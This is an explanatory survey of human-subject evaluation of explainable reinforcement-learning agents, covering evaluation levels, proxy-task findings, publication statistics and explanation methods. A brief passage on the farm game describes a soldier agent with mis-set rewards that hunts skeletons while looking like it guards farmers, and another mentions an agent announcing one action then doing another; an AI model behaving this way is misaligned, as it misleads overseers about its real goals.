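# Human-subject studies with fully realised AI agents as a way to evaluate explainable AI

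## What does it mean to test an explainable agent on people?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) studies ways to explain to people, in terms they can understand, why an AI system produced an output or took an action. Some AI systems, such as a program that labels X-rays, make one judgement at a time. Others, such as a drone or a computer-controlled game character, are agents, which repeatedly observe an environment and choose actions in it. A human-subject study of an explainable agent shows participants the agent and its explanations, then measures what they can do, such as predict the agent's next move, work out why it failed, or do a job alongside it.

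*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) illustrates such studies with a small game. Farmers on a grid of tiles till the soil, fetch water, plant and harvest. Skeletons try to kill everyone. Soldiers kill skeletons, but their main duty is to protect the farmers. A computer program controls one of the soldiers. At each step, it takes in the state of the game (where everyone stands and where the rivers and bridges are) and chooses to move north, south, east or west, or to attack.

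An agent's policy π is the rule that picks an action π(s) in each state s. A programmer could write the soldier's policy by hand, but in this field the soldier more often learns it through reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect as much reward as possible over a whole game. Suppose the designers award a point for every moment a farmer stays alive and a fraction of a point for every dead skeleton. The soldier then finds a way to guard farmers by trial and error, without being told how. The resulting policy is usually stored in a neural network, a large array of numbers that people can't interpret by reading it. If the designers get the points slightly wrong, the soldier may learn to hunt skeletons and ignore the farmers, even though its behaviour looks like guarding for long stretches of play.

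An observer has to form a mental model of how the agent works by watching what it does. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) treats explanation as a way of bringing that model into line with the agent's actual goals and capabilities. Whether an explanation succeeds then depends partly on what the observer already believes, which is a major reason to test explanations on people.

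### Kinds of explanation

A local explanation accounts for one action, for example that the soldier went north because the easternmost skeleton was closing in on the farmer. A global explanation describes the whole policy, for example that the soldier protects farmers first and hunts skeletons only when no farmer is in danger. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, hypothesise that people need global explanations when they are looking for bias or for scientific understanding, and local ones when they want a particular decision justified, such as the refusal of a loan.

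Participants in an experiment often receive local explanations but face questions that call for global ones. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 30 people saw learned agents play the strategy game StarCraft II. A third got no explanation of the agents' actions, and the rest got one of two types of local explanation. All of them then had to predict what the agent would do next, which requires generalising from the moves already explained to a situation that no explanation covered.

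Explanations also differ in how they relate to the policy. Some policies are interpretable enough to serve as their own explanation. For example, the soldier might follow a short decision tree, which is a branching list of questions. If a skeleton is within three tiles of a farmer, the soldier goes towards the skeleton; otherwise, it stays near the farmer. A reader can trace any action through a tree this short, but few people could follow one with four thousand branches.

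When the policy is a neural network, a separate method has to add the explanation afterwards, for instance by highlighting the parts of the map that most influenced the choice. This post-hoc explanation can be clear and plausible but still wrong about the policy. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it describes the process that produced the behaviour. A short tree that the soldier really follows has perfect fidelity by construction, but researchers have to check the fidelity of a post-hoc explanation.

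### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. They had machine learning in general in mind, but the levels also apply fairly easily to agents.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on the real task. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose, doctors should diagnose with it, perhaps on a shortened version of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the machine's explanations with ones humans produce for the same purpose. For the soldier, a suitable study would have players run a farm beside it and would count the harvest. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they directly test whether the system serves its purpose.

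Human-grounded evaluation still uses human participants but gives them a simpler task. Participants can be members of the public, so researchers can recruit more of them for less money. Doshi-Velez and Kim give three formats, all of which suit a single frozen frame of the soldier's game. In forward simulation, participants see the situation and an explanation and say which action the soldier will take. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the action and say what would have to change on the map for the soldier to do something else. In a forced choice, they pick the better of two explanations. This last format records only their opinion, and people can think they understand an agent when they don't.

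Functionally-grounded evaluation measures a formal property that is supposed to track intelligibility, such as the number of branches in a decision tree, and involves no people. It takes little time or money, but the measurement is useful only if earlier experiments with people have tied the property to understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore reserve this level mostly for kinds of model that have already passed such experiments, along with methods too immature to test on people and cases where a human experiment would be unethical.

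These levels classify the person and the task but not whether the system under test exists, so the reality of the agent needs its own scale. Researchers could pair a player with a soldier that a hidden colleague controls, and the player's task would be as real as before. Or they could train an AI soldier and then ask people online just one multiple-choice question about a screenshot.

### How much of the agent is real

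| Step | What acts | Where the explanations come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined scenario | Nothing; participants consider a described agent | Researchers write them |
| 2. Wizard-of-Oz | A hidden human plays part or all of the machine | The hidden human, at least in part |
| 3. Hand-designed policy | A program following rules that its designers wrote | The rules themselves |
| 4. Recorded learned agent | A trained agent, in behaviour captured beforehand | A method that computes them from the agent |
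| 5. Live learned agent | A trained agent, acting while the participant watches or plays | The same kind of method, running as the agent acts |

Kola, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2021), in *Using Psychological Characteristics of Situations for Social Situation Comprehension in Support Agents*, did early-stage work on an assistant that advises people which of two clashing meetings to attend. They trained models to predict how people rank meetings, but did not aim to build the assistant. For the user study, they designed the explanations themselves, following the pattern that the second meeting involves more duty and people usually put duty first. Participants judged these explanations for hypothetical meetings. This method can show what sort of reason people find satisfying before anyone builds the assistant, but not how they would cope with an assistant that is sometimes wrong.

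An experiment low on this scale can still be careful. In the survey for *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), software assigned people evenly to receive a full explanation of a robot's behaviour, a contrastive one (why this action rather than that one), or none. The robots, one of which made pancakes while another did search and rescue, were described in scenarios.

The second step is named after the man behind the curtain in *The Wizard of Oz*. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) studied how conversations about explanations unfold, including the follow-up questions and arguments. They derived a model of such conversations from 398 existing dialogues, then tested it on 101 new ones with 14 participants. A real algorithm made the predictions under discussion, but a hidden human worded the explanations,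 so the researchers didn't first have to build a machine that could converse.

At the third step, the soldier would run on a script. When it turned north, the screen would show the rule that fired, which tells it to approach any skeleton within three tiles of a farmer. Both the agent and the explanation would be real, but the behaviour would be easy to explain because a person wrote the rules in terms that people use. Early AI systems explained themselves in roughly this way. They reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them, but Gunning and Aha (2019) point out in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that a summary of a system's inner workings often failed to give users the understanding they needed.

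*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) fits the fourth step. It tests a method that computes explanations for the unexpected actions a reinforcement learning agent sometimes takes. In an online survey, 70 people tried to identify which features of the agent's surroundings had caused these actions, 37 of them with the explanations and 33 without. The agent's behaviour in a survey is the same for everyone, which makes the two groups easy to compare, but participants can't set up a new situation and see what the agent does.

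A participant at the fifth step can act on the agent's explanations. In an example sketched by Gyevnar and Towers, the participant plays the farmer. The soldier announces that it is about to cross the bridge because a skeleton is coming from the south, and the participant moves closer so that the soldier can fight and guard at once. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) comes close to this with a running system. In that study, 131 people used a planning tool, asked it for explanations, revised what they wanted from the plan and tried again, earning a bonus of up to £5 that depended on how good a plan they reached. The tool is a planner, which searches for a sequence of actions that meets stated goals, so the study has the live exchange but no learned policy. Because participants were free to ignore the explanations, the researchers kept only those who had opened the explanation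 interface at least once. A study that shows everyone the explanations would not need this filter.

A fully realised agent, in the strict sense, is an implemented agent that chooses its own actions and whose explanations come from its own decision process. The last three steps all meet that description to some degree, but their order is approximate. For example, a scripted soldier can play live against a participant, while a recording of a far more sophisticated soldier cannot.

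The agent and the explanations can also be real or staged independently of each other. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move, first without help and then with explanations. These came from the method under test, a fixed template and a human expert. The study used the expert's staged explanations as an upper bound on quality, much as Doshi-Velez and Kim had advised. Madumal and colleagues similarly combined real predictions with human wording. A person could also secretly steer the soldier while software explains its moves, though it is hard to see what the software would be explaining.

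### Where the practice came from

Research on machines that explain themselves goes back to the 1970s, and the practice of testing systems on their intended users comes largely from the study of human-computer interaction. The explainable AI (XAI) programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, combined the two on a large scale. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to the retrospective *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021).

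The programme already defined explainable AI as more than justifying single decisions. A system had to explain its rationale, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it would behave in future. It was intended for users who depend on it, such as an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle. At a briefing for prospective bidders, Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, set out the steps every developer would follow: train a model, join it to an explanation interface, and give the combined system to users with a task to perform. The effectiveness of the explanations would be judged by their effect on those users.

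Eleven teams worked on this, and a twelfth worked on the psychology of explanation. Five of the eleven worked only on data analysis, such as picking out events in video. The other six worked on autonomy, meaning agents with learned policies, either alone or together with data analysis. Oregon State University built its own strategy-game engine and an interface that let users move among thousands of an agent's decisions. The Palo Alto Research Center worked with a simulated unmanned aircraft. Carnegie Mellon University developed both policies that are explainable in themselves and methods for explaining existing opaque ones.

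Gunning and Aha concede that an automatic measure of explainability would have been convenient, but insist that only experiments with people can establish whether an explanation helps. The evaluation plan had four conditions: the new system with its explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and a conventional system that explains nothing. The teams were to measure users' satisfaction, the accuracy of their mental models, their task performance, and whether they trusted and doubted the system at the right times. Gunning's briefing listed the ability to correct the system's errors as extra credit.

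By 2021 the programme could point to 12,700 participants, according to Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. A researcher guided about 1,900 of them through the experiment, and the rest worked unsupervised, often online. The slide cites an evaluation report from May 2019, so it is unclear how much of the programme the total covers, and it does not separate studies of agents from studies of other systems, such as image classifiers. The same slide lists findings in single lines, without effect sizes. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only the decisions. However, explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse.

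## Why is it not enough to test an explanation by itself?

Many studies have participants do nothing except read explanations, so they would not reveal the extra effort observed in the DARPA programme. They show people an explanation artefact, which is an explanation detached from any running system, such as a single heat map or written sentence, and ask what people make of it. An end-to-end study instead tests the agent, the method that generates its explanations, the interface and the person together.

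The argument for end-to-end studies is really several separate claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Hand-picked explanations

Researchers who test an explanation by itself have to choose which one to show. If they want to know whether people understand the soldier's explanations, they will tend to pick a moment when the soldier does something sensible and the explanation reads well. In use, the same method would also have to explain the moments when the soldier wavers between two farmers, and it might sometimes name an irrelevant river tile as the main reason for an attack. Neither the participants nor the researchers can tell from three good explanations how often the method produces bad ones.

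The support-agent study, in which people judged advice about clashing meetings, shows how carefully researchers can select what goes into an artefact. Kola and colleagues acknowledge that they had no working agent yet and wrote the explanations themselves. They took the reasons from the few features that weighed most in their predictive models, and paired meetings that differed in only one relevant respect so that each explanation could name the deciding feature. For example, Alice, a hypothetical user, should go to the second meeting because a colleague needs her help there, whereas the first is just an exchange of updates. In a real diary, two clashing meetings might differ in five respects, some favouring one meeting and some the other. A working assistant would have to decide which to mention, and it would sometimes choose badly.

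In the first of two experiments, 100 people each saw four pairs of meetings with one kind of explanation. Participants judged whether the serious explanations were complete, satisfying and likely to convince Alice, and about 70% of these judgements were favourable. However, this figure covers only the 73% of cases in which participants had already chosen the same meeting as the agent. Participants who had chosen the other meeting were asked only whether the explanation was convincing. They said it was in 40% of cases when it appealed to a psychological characteristic such as duty, and in about 22% when it appealed to a plain fact such as who was helping whom. Kola and colleagues conclude that people were partly rating the advice itself. Users will often disagree with a working assistant's advice, and an explanation arguably matters most when they do.

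### Attention

A participant who plays the farmer has to water crops and avoid skeletons, so reading about the soldier's reasons takes time away from those tasks. In an artefact study, participants read the explanation with no other tasks competing for their attention.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether this changes the results. They ran one experiment with a proxy task, which stands in for the task a system is meant to support, and another with the task itself. Both used the same 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. In the proxy task, participants were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, they saw the AI's recommendation, could choose whether to study its explanation, and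 then answered the question themselves.

Each participant who received explanations saw two kinds, on 12 plates each. One kind showed four other plates that the AI classed as similar and left participants to draw their own conclusion. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was simulated and gave the right answer 75% of the time. The researchers had planted its mistakes, and on one plate it misidentified apples and beets as avocados and bacon.

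| | Predicting the AI's answer (183 people) | Deciding with the AI's help (65 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean trust, out of 5 | Examples 3.55, ingredients 3.40 | Examples 3.44, ingredients 3.68 |
| Kind that most people preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct answers overall | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Correct answers when the AI was in error | Examples 40%, ingredients 41% | Examples 63%, ingredients 48% |

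The two tasks produced opposite results on which explanations people trusted and preferred. The most important difference in the decision task was that people were much better at overruling a mistaken AI if they had seen examples, and the prediction scores did not show this.

Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the reversal. Participants in the proxy task had to work through every explanation, and they preferred the examples, which they found less demanding. In the decision task, participants could accept the recommendation without the hard work of checking a list of ingredients. A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as people had in the proxy task. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay attention.

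The tasks differed in more than attention, which makes them harder to compare. The researchers recruited separately for the two experiments and paid participants $2 for one and $5 for the other. The explanations in the decision task also stated the AI's recommendation. The differences in trust are small too, although the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

A more important limit is that the AI doesn't act in either experiment. It only gives advice about a photograph, which has no effect on the next one. Because the AI was simulated, the explanations were staged even in the decision task. The experiments are therefore good evidence for using realistic tasks, but they can't show that the agent has to be real.

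*How explainable AI affects human performance* reviews 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a real classifier's answer. The maps helped less often when the participant's task was about the image than when it was about the AI. Across all the tasks, the maps quite often made no difference or even made people do worse.

### What the agent does next

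An explanation of an action can turn out to be wrong a moment later. Suppose the player reads on the screen that the soldier is crossing the bridge to protect the farmer, but the soldier then walks past the farmer to chase a distant skeleton. The player then has reason to doubt the next message, like the participant in a study with the cooking game Overcooked who saw the agent announce one thing and do another. Someone who sees only a captioned screenshot can't discover such a mismatch, because the game stops there.

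People can still catch some errors in an artefact. Buçinca's participants could see beets on the plate where the AI had listed bacon. They could not check the explanation against what the AI did later, but a recording would let them do so if it continued past the moment explained. This claim therefore counts against single frames more than against online surveys as such.

Timing is harder to test without a running system. Even a clear explanation is useless to the player if it arrives after the skeleton has struck. A method that needs ten seconds to produce an explanation might do well in a survey, where researchers can prepare explanations in advance, but fail in the game.

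Repetition also matters, since a player gains nothing from reading the same message for the twentieth time. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that takes the same detour around construction work every day. The passenger already trusts the decision, so explaining it every day wastes their time. This seems right, but it is an argument from common sense that the paper's chess experiment does not test.

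There is a little evidence that a series of explanations affects people differently from a single one. In Buçinca's think-aloud sessions, participants tended to forgive an error that seemed reasonable for an AI, but they lost much more trust when an error didn't fit with the others. One participant had worked out that the AI went by shape and colour, and couldn't see why it had failed on one dessert after recognising others. Someone who saw only one plate couldn't have had that reaction. The sessions had only eleven participants, so this evidence is tentative.

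### Ratings and results

High ratings don't show that explanations help people do anything, even when the explanations are typical and people see them in a realistic setting. In the decision task with the plates of food, 68% of participants found the AI that listed ingredients more helpful, but the lists made them worse at spotting its mistakes.

The ratings were still of some use. Buçinca and colleagues also had a group of 19 people who got recommendations without explanations. People who saw explanations rated the AI higher for trust and helpfulness than this group did, and they also answered more questions correctly (74% against 68%). So the ratings correctly indicated that giving explanations was better than giving none, but they were misleading about which kind to use, which is what a designer who has already decided to provide explanations needs to know.

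Shymanski and colleagues go further and argue that almost any explanation will raise satisfaction, so higher ratings than a group that received none are weak evidence that an explanation is good. In their experiment, an assistant recommended chess moves. Some participants also got a useful reason, such as that the move forks the king and rook (attacks both at once). Others got a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the reasons. They were told that the move was the most advantageous, which they already knew because the assistant had recommended it. A third group got no explanation. All participants then had to find the best moves in new puzzles, so the researchers could compare satisfaction with learning. They conclude that satisfaction rises whatever the quality of the explanation, and that studies should also measure performance.

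People don't like every empty explanation. Kola and colleagues gave one group irrelevant reasons, such as that Alice should attend a meeting because it is spring, and participants strongly disliked them. Perhaps people only like explanations that sound relevant, but an explanation can sound relevant without being useful.

Explanations can also fail to improve professionals' work. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes a test, run with the financial company Feedzai, in which fraud analysts reviewed past online purchases. The researchers knew which purchases had been fraudulent. Explanations from three popular methods did not improve the analysts' decisions compared with showing them the model's prediction alone. This result is harder to dismiss than one from a simulation because the explanations came from real methods and the users were the intended ones.

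### How often researchers test with people

These criticisms concern studies that at least involve people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) estimated how many papers do. They worked with a professional librarian to search Scopus, a large database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read those papers and found that 128 had run one, or 0.7% of the total. Some of the rest claimed that their system was explainable by design and so needed no test. Others compared their system's output with human-labelled data but never showed anyone the explanations.

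The figure of 0.7% is almost certainly too low. A paper was among the 253 only if its title or abstract had a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The search terms did not include "study", "survey" or "participants". The search could therefore miss an abstract that reported a user study with 70 participants, and the researchers counted the 18,001 papers that did not match as untested without reading them. Other reviews have used broader search terms. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) included "user study" and "user survey", and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) included "user study" and "participant".

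The first stage of the search looked for "XAI" or for phrases such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning". It would therefore have missed work on agents that was described only as explainable reinforcement learning. Suh and colleagues also left out workshop papers, and they acknowledge that their total includes some work that needs no test on users, such as research that uses explanations to make scientific discoveries. They point out that if they were wrong by a factor of ten, the share would still be only 7%.

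Counts based on the contents of the papers are higher. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers 238 papers in the area closest to acting agents, 55 of which (23%) had a user study. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, examined 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found user studies in 11%. This figure is approximate because they used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched their own in 88% of 25 spot checks. An older review cited by Suh and colleagues found that one in five of about 300 papers included an evaluation with users. The share in well-known venues is probably between a tenth and a quarter.

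Many existing tests are poor. Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, analysed 607 explainable AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues had found. They report that most of these studies fall short on reproducibility, on comparison with a baseline (such as the same system without explanations) or on the use of placebo explanations. In most, the participants and circumstances also bear little resemblance to those the system is meant for. Researchers need a baseline to tell whether the explanations added anything, and a placebo to tell whether any benefit came from the content or just from the presence of some text.

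Suh and colleagues found similar problems in the 128 papers they examined. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many just asked participants whether they found the system explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one, such as one with grammatical errors.

### Methods before foundations

Moshkovitz and colleagues see the shortage of human tests as part of a larger problem. They argue that the field should have decided what an explanation is for, and how to tell whether it worked, before developing methods. In their sample, 77% of papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to achieve. More than half claimed to check fidelity, but an explanation can describe a model accurately and still not help the person reading it.

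Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. About 44% said that not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation was a problem, and only 12% had run a user study. Yet about three-quarters said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found the methods useful may have been more likely to answer, and that practitioners in earlier research were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. In effect, the survey collected more ratings without measuring performance.

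Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability research has no clear sign of progress, whereas deep learning researchers could at least see their predictions getting more accurate. This is their answer to the objection that deep learning and other parts of machine learning also began with trial and error, and the theory came later. They want studies to name a task and a group of users, then measure whether the explanations improve performance on that task. They do not call for a halt to new methods, and they exempt research that studies the insides of models to advance scientific understanding.

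Their evidence comes from machine learning in general, with image-related applications the most common, so it provides little direct information about agents. But the problem is likely to be at least as bad for agents. An explanation of a classifier accounts for one output, while an explanation of an agent might concern the current move, the plan behind it or the whole policy. A paper that doesn't specify which one is being explained can hardly test whether people understood it.

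### What an isolated test does well

A good argument for testing an explanation by itself is that an artefact study can change one thing and hold everything else constant. An end-to-end study measures the combined effect of several things, so the cause of a failure can be unclear. When a player and the soldier lose the farm together, the soldier's policy may be bad, or the policy may be good and the explanations wrong. The explanations may also be accurate but in a corner of the screen where nobody looks, or the player may just be new to the game.

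Kola and colleagues restricted their pairs of meetings so that people could judge a type of reason without also judging whether the agent had picked the right one. A working assistant that sometimes picked the wrong one would have spoiled the comparison. A live agent also reacts to what each participant does, so no two people have quite the same session.

Artefact studies are also cheaper. Buçinca and colleagues concede that insisting on realistic tasks might slow innovation, and call for easier tests that correctly predict the results of realistic ones. Candidates include simulated users and Wizard-of-Oz studies.

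Careful design can partly separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of the agent and interface. If researchers randomly assign people to use the same agent and interface with or without explanations, they can attribute a difference between the groups to the explanations. But a finding of no difference is still hard to interpret. The fraud analysts might have found the explanations confusing, ignored them, or learned nothing new from them, and researchers can't tell which from the analysts' decisions alone.

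Some objections to testing an explanation by itself can be met without a complete system. A realistic task makes participants divide their attention between the explanation and other demands, even if the AI is simulated, and a long enough recording lets them compare an explanation with what follows. A real explanation method is most clearly needed to answer the objection that researchers hand-pick their examples, and it has to be run on situations that they didn't choose for their neatness.

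Researchers might therefore sensibly start by testing an artefact, to screen out explanations that people can't understand. If people can't work out what a highlighted map means when it is their only task, they are unlikely to do so while skeletons are attacking them. A good result is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because the two kinds of food explanation did equally well when people only had to predict what the AI would decide, but differed when people had to judge whether it was wrong.

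## How does a working agent produce its own explanations?

To explain situations that nobody picked in advance, researchers need a program that turns information about the agent into a picture or a sentence. The information it can use depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

Many reinforcement learning agents choose by comparing numbers called Q-values. Q(s,a) is the reward the agent can expect in total if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define it in a form equivalent to

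Q(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. E means the average over the ways the game might go, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent calculates a Q-value for each available action and takes the action with the highest Q-value. If the soldier's Q-value is 7.1 for going north and 6.4 for attacking, it goes north.

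The agent uses these numbers to choose its move, but the player can learn almost nothing from them. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a robot that loses reward for being near stairs and so learns to take another route. After training, its Q-values show that one route is worth less than the other, but not that stairs are the reason. An explanation method has to recover some of this missing information.

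### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map laid over the game to show which parts of the screen most affect the agent's choice. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) describe several versions in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. Perturbation saliency and object saliency alter part of the image that the agent receives, run the network again and record how much the scores for the actions change. Perturbation saliency blurs one small region at a time, while object saliency paints over a whole object, such as a skeleton, with the background colour. Jacobian saliency uses calculus to find how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the scores.

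The saliency map comes from the agent's own network, and it can correctly show which pixels matter while the viewer is wrong about why. Atrey and colleagues demonstrate this with Breakout, a game in which the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A famous claim is that agents trained on this game learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball at it. One agent's saliency map had a bright patch on the tunnel, which seemed to confirm the claim. The researchers then moved the tunnel by shifting or mirroring the bricks, in some tests along with the ball and paddle. If the agent had been aiming at tunnels, a similar patch should have appeared at the new position, but the pattern changed.

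Few researchers had made such checks. Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, the researchers took the bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed what it had learned. Only three of the 46 claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

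Blurring or painting over a frame also creates an image that the game would never produce, so the network may respond to it in ways that have little to do with normal play. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by changing the game itself.

### Reward split by type

Reward decomposition breaks the Q-value into parts with names. Before training, the designers divide the reward into types, such as damage to enemies and damage to allies in a strategy game. The agent then learns a separate Q-value for each type c, and these add up to the overall value, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* sets out:

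Q(s,a) = Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

A neural network can decompose reward by using one shared body with several output "heads", each of which estimates the future reward of one type, according to *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022). The agent still picks the action with the highest total. The person usually sees a bar for each type of reward under each action.

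*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes figures for two possible moves in Gopher, an Atari game about protecting a garden from a burrowing animal. The reward has one component for the gopher and another for the ground.

| Action | Gopher | Ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move left | 0.882 | 0.683 | 1.565 |
| Move left and fire | 0.486 | 0.730 | 1.216 |
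| Difference | +0.396 | −0.047 | +0.349 |

The totals show only that moving left is better, while the components show that the agent expects it to bring slightly less reward from the ground but much more from the gopher.

When there are many types of reward, even the differences can be too much to read. A minimal sufficient explanation, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes as a more compact version of the same comparison, keeps only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose that by going north rather than attacking, the soldier gains 5 points for living farmers and 1 for its own health but loses 3 for dead skeletons. The 5 points for farmers outweigh the loss on their own, so the explanation leaves out health.

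The agent chooses by the sum of these parts, so the bars show part of the actual decision. They can still mislead, because the values are estimates of future reward and may be wrong. The bars also show which rewards the agent predicts but not when it predicts they will arrive, as *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) notes. A tall bar for living farmers could refer to a rescue in the next second or to one much later.

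A less obvious problem is that a head may learn its values for behaviour that differs from the agent's. Suppose the head for dead skeletons learns its values as though the soldier will only hunt from the next step onwards. Its bar will then include kills that the real soldier will never make, because it keeps going back to the farmers. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) notes that researchers first split rewards to speed up learning. A split that is good enough for that purpose may not be good enough for an explanation.

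### The look-ahead tree

Some agents plan by imagining what will happen next, which gives the explanation more to work with. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, built one for a two-player game based on StarCraft II. Every 30 seconds, each player can make purchases that affect the next wave of fighting. To decide what to buy, the agent uses three components that it has learned:

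- a model that predicts the state of the game after the next wave, given both players' actions
- a ranker that scores the possible actions, so that the agent can discard poor ones early
- a value function that estimates how good a state is, which the agent applies to the last states it imagines.

Together these produce a tree with the current state as its root. Each branch is a possible action and leads to a predicted state, from which more branches grow. The person sees small pictures of the states and can follow the branches to see what the agent expected after each purchase.

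Dodge and colleagues call the full tree a sound and complete explanation of the decision, since the agent bases its choice on nothing else. But the full tree is far too big to read, so the interface shows only some of the actions, and a person could easily conclude that the agent never considered a move that the interface left out. The value function is learned, and the tree contains the score it gives each final state but not how it arrived at that score. Someone who asks why the agent prefers one imagined future to another may therefore get only a number.

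An explanation can be faithful even when it shows a wrong prediction. If the tree predicts an attack by marines that never comes, the agent still acted on that prediction, so a person who notices the error has found a flaw in the agent.

A "model-free" agent has learned no model of how its environment changes. Dodge and colleagues could show such an agent in the same interface only as a tree of depth one, with the available actions but no predicted future states.

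### The current subtask

A hierarchical policy makes decisions at two levels, and the higher-level decision may already be easy to put into words. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026), in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, used such an agent in Overcooked-AI, where a person and an agent cook and serve soup together. A network called the Manager chooses one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion from the dispenser or serving the soup. A second network, the Worker, then chooses the individual moves to carry it out. The software sends the Manager's choice to the Worker and also inserts it into a sentence template, such as "I'm going to [subtask]."

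The Manager chooses a subtask at every timestep, in a game that runs at ten frames a second. In a pilot with eight graduate students, a constant stream of these choices was overwhelming, and many of the changes did not matter to the other player. The researchers therefore added triggers, so that the agent speaks only when the person is in its way, its subtask is essential to the soup, it has travelled a certain distance, or its subtask changes. After speaking, it stays silent for at least six seconds.

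The subtask is a real part of the agent's decision, but the researchers wrote the words around it. One template begins "Excuse me, I want to", which suggests that the agent has noticed a colleague with plans of their own. According to Fernandes and Sardinha, however, the Manager has no model of the person's goals and treats their position as part of the kitchen layout. The sentence also gives no reason for the subtask, so a player who hears that the agent is fetching a dish can't tell whether it has seen that the soup is nearly ready.

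### Models trained beside the agent

Reward bars, look-ahead trees and subtasks come directly from the process that selects the agent's action. Other methods fit a second model to the agent's behaviour or experience and explain that model instead. Removing this second model would not change how the agent plays, whereas removing the Manager would leave the cooking agent with no subtask to carry out.

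Qing and colleagues draw a similar line, but they count saliency maps as post-hoc explanations even though these involve no second model.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) trained a second model to trace a chain of causes from an action to the agent's goal. They first drew a graph for a simplified version of StarCraft II. The graph's nodes were quantities such as the number of workers, supply depots, barracks and army units. Its arrows ran from causes to effects, and each was labelled with an action. While the agent trained, they used its recorded experience to fit equations to the graph. For example, one equation used the number of workers to estimate how many supply depots there would be after the agent built one.

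To answer a question such as "Why did you build a supply depot?", the software follows the arrows from that action until it reaches a reward. In this case, more depots allow a bigger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. If the chain is long, the person sees only its first and last links.

A "why not" question needs two chains. Suppose someone asks why the agent didn't build barracks. The agent has one supply depot, and according to the equations, barracks would have been the better choice if it had three. Both chains end in destroyed units and buildings, so the software keeps only the difference between one depot and three. A template turns that difference into the answer that the agent preferred a supply depot in order to have more depots, with the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

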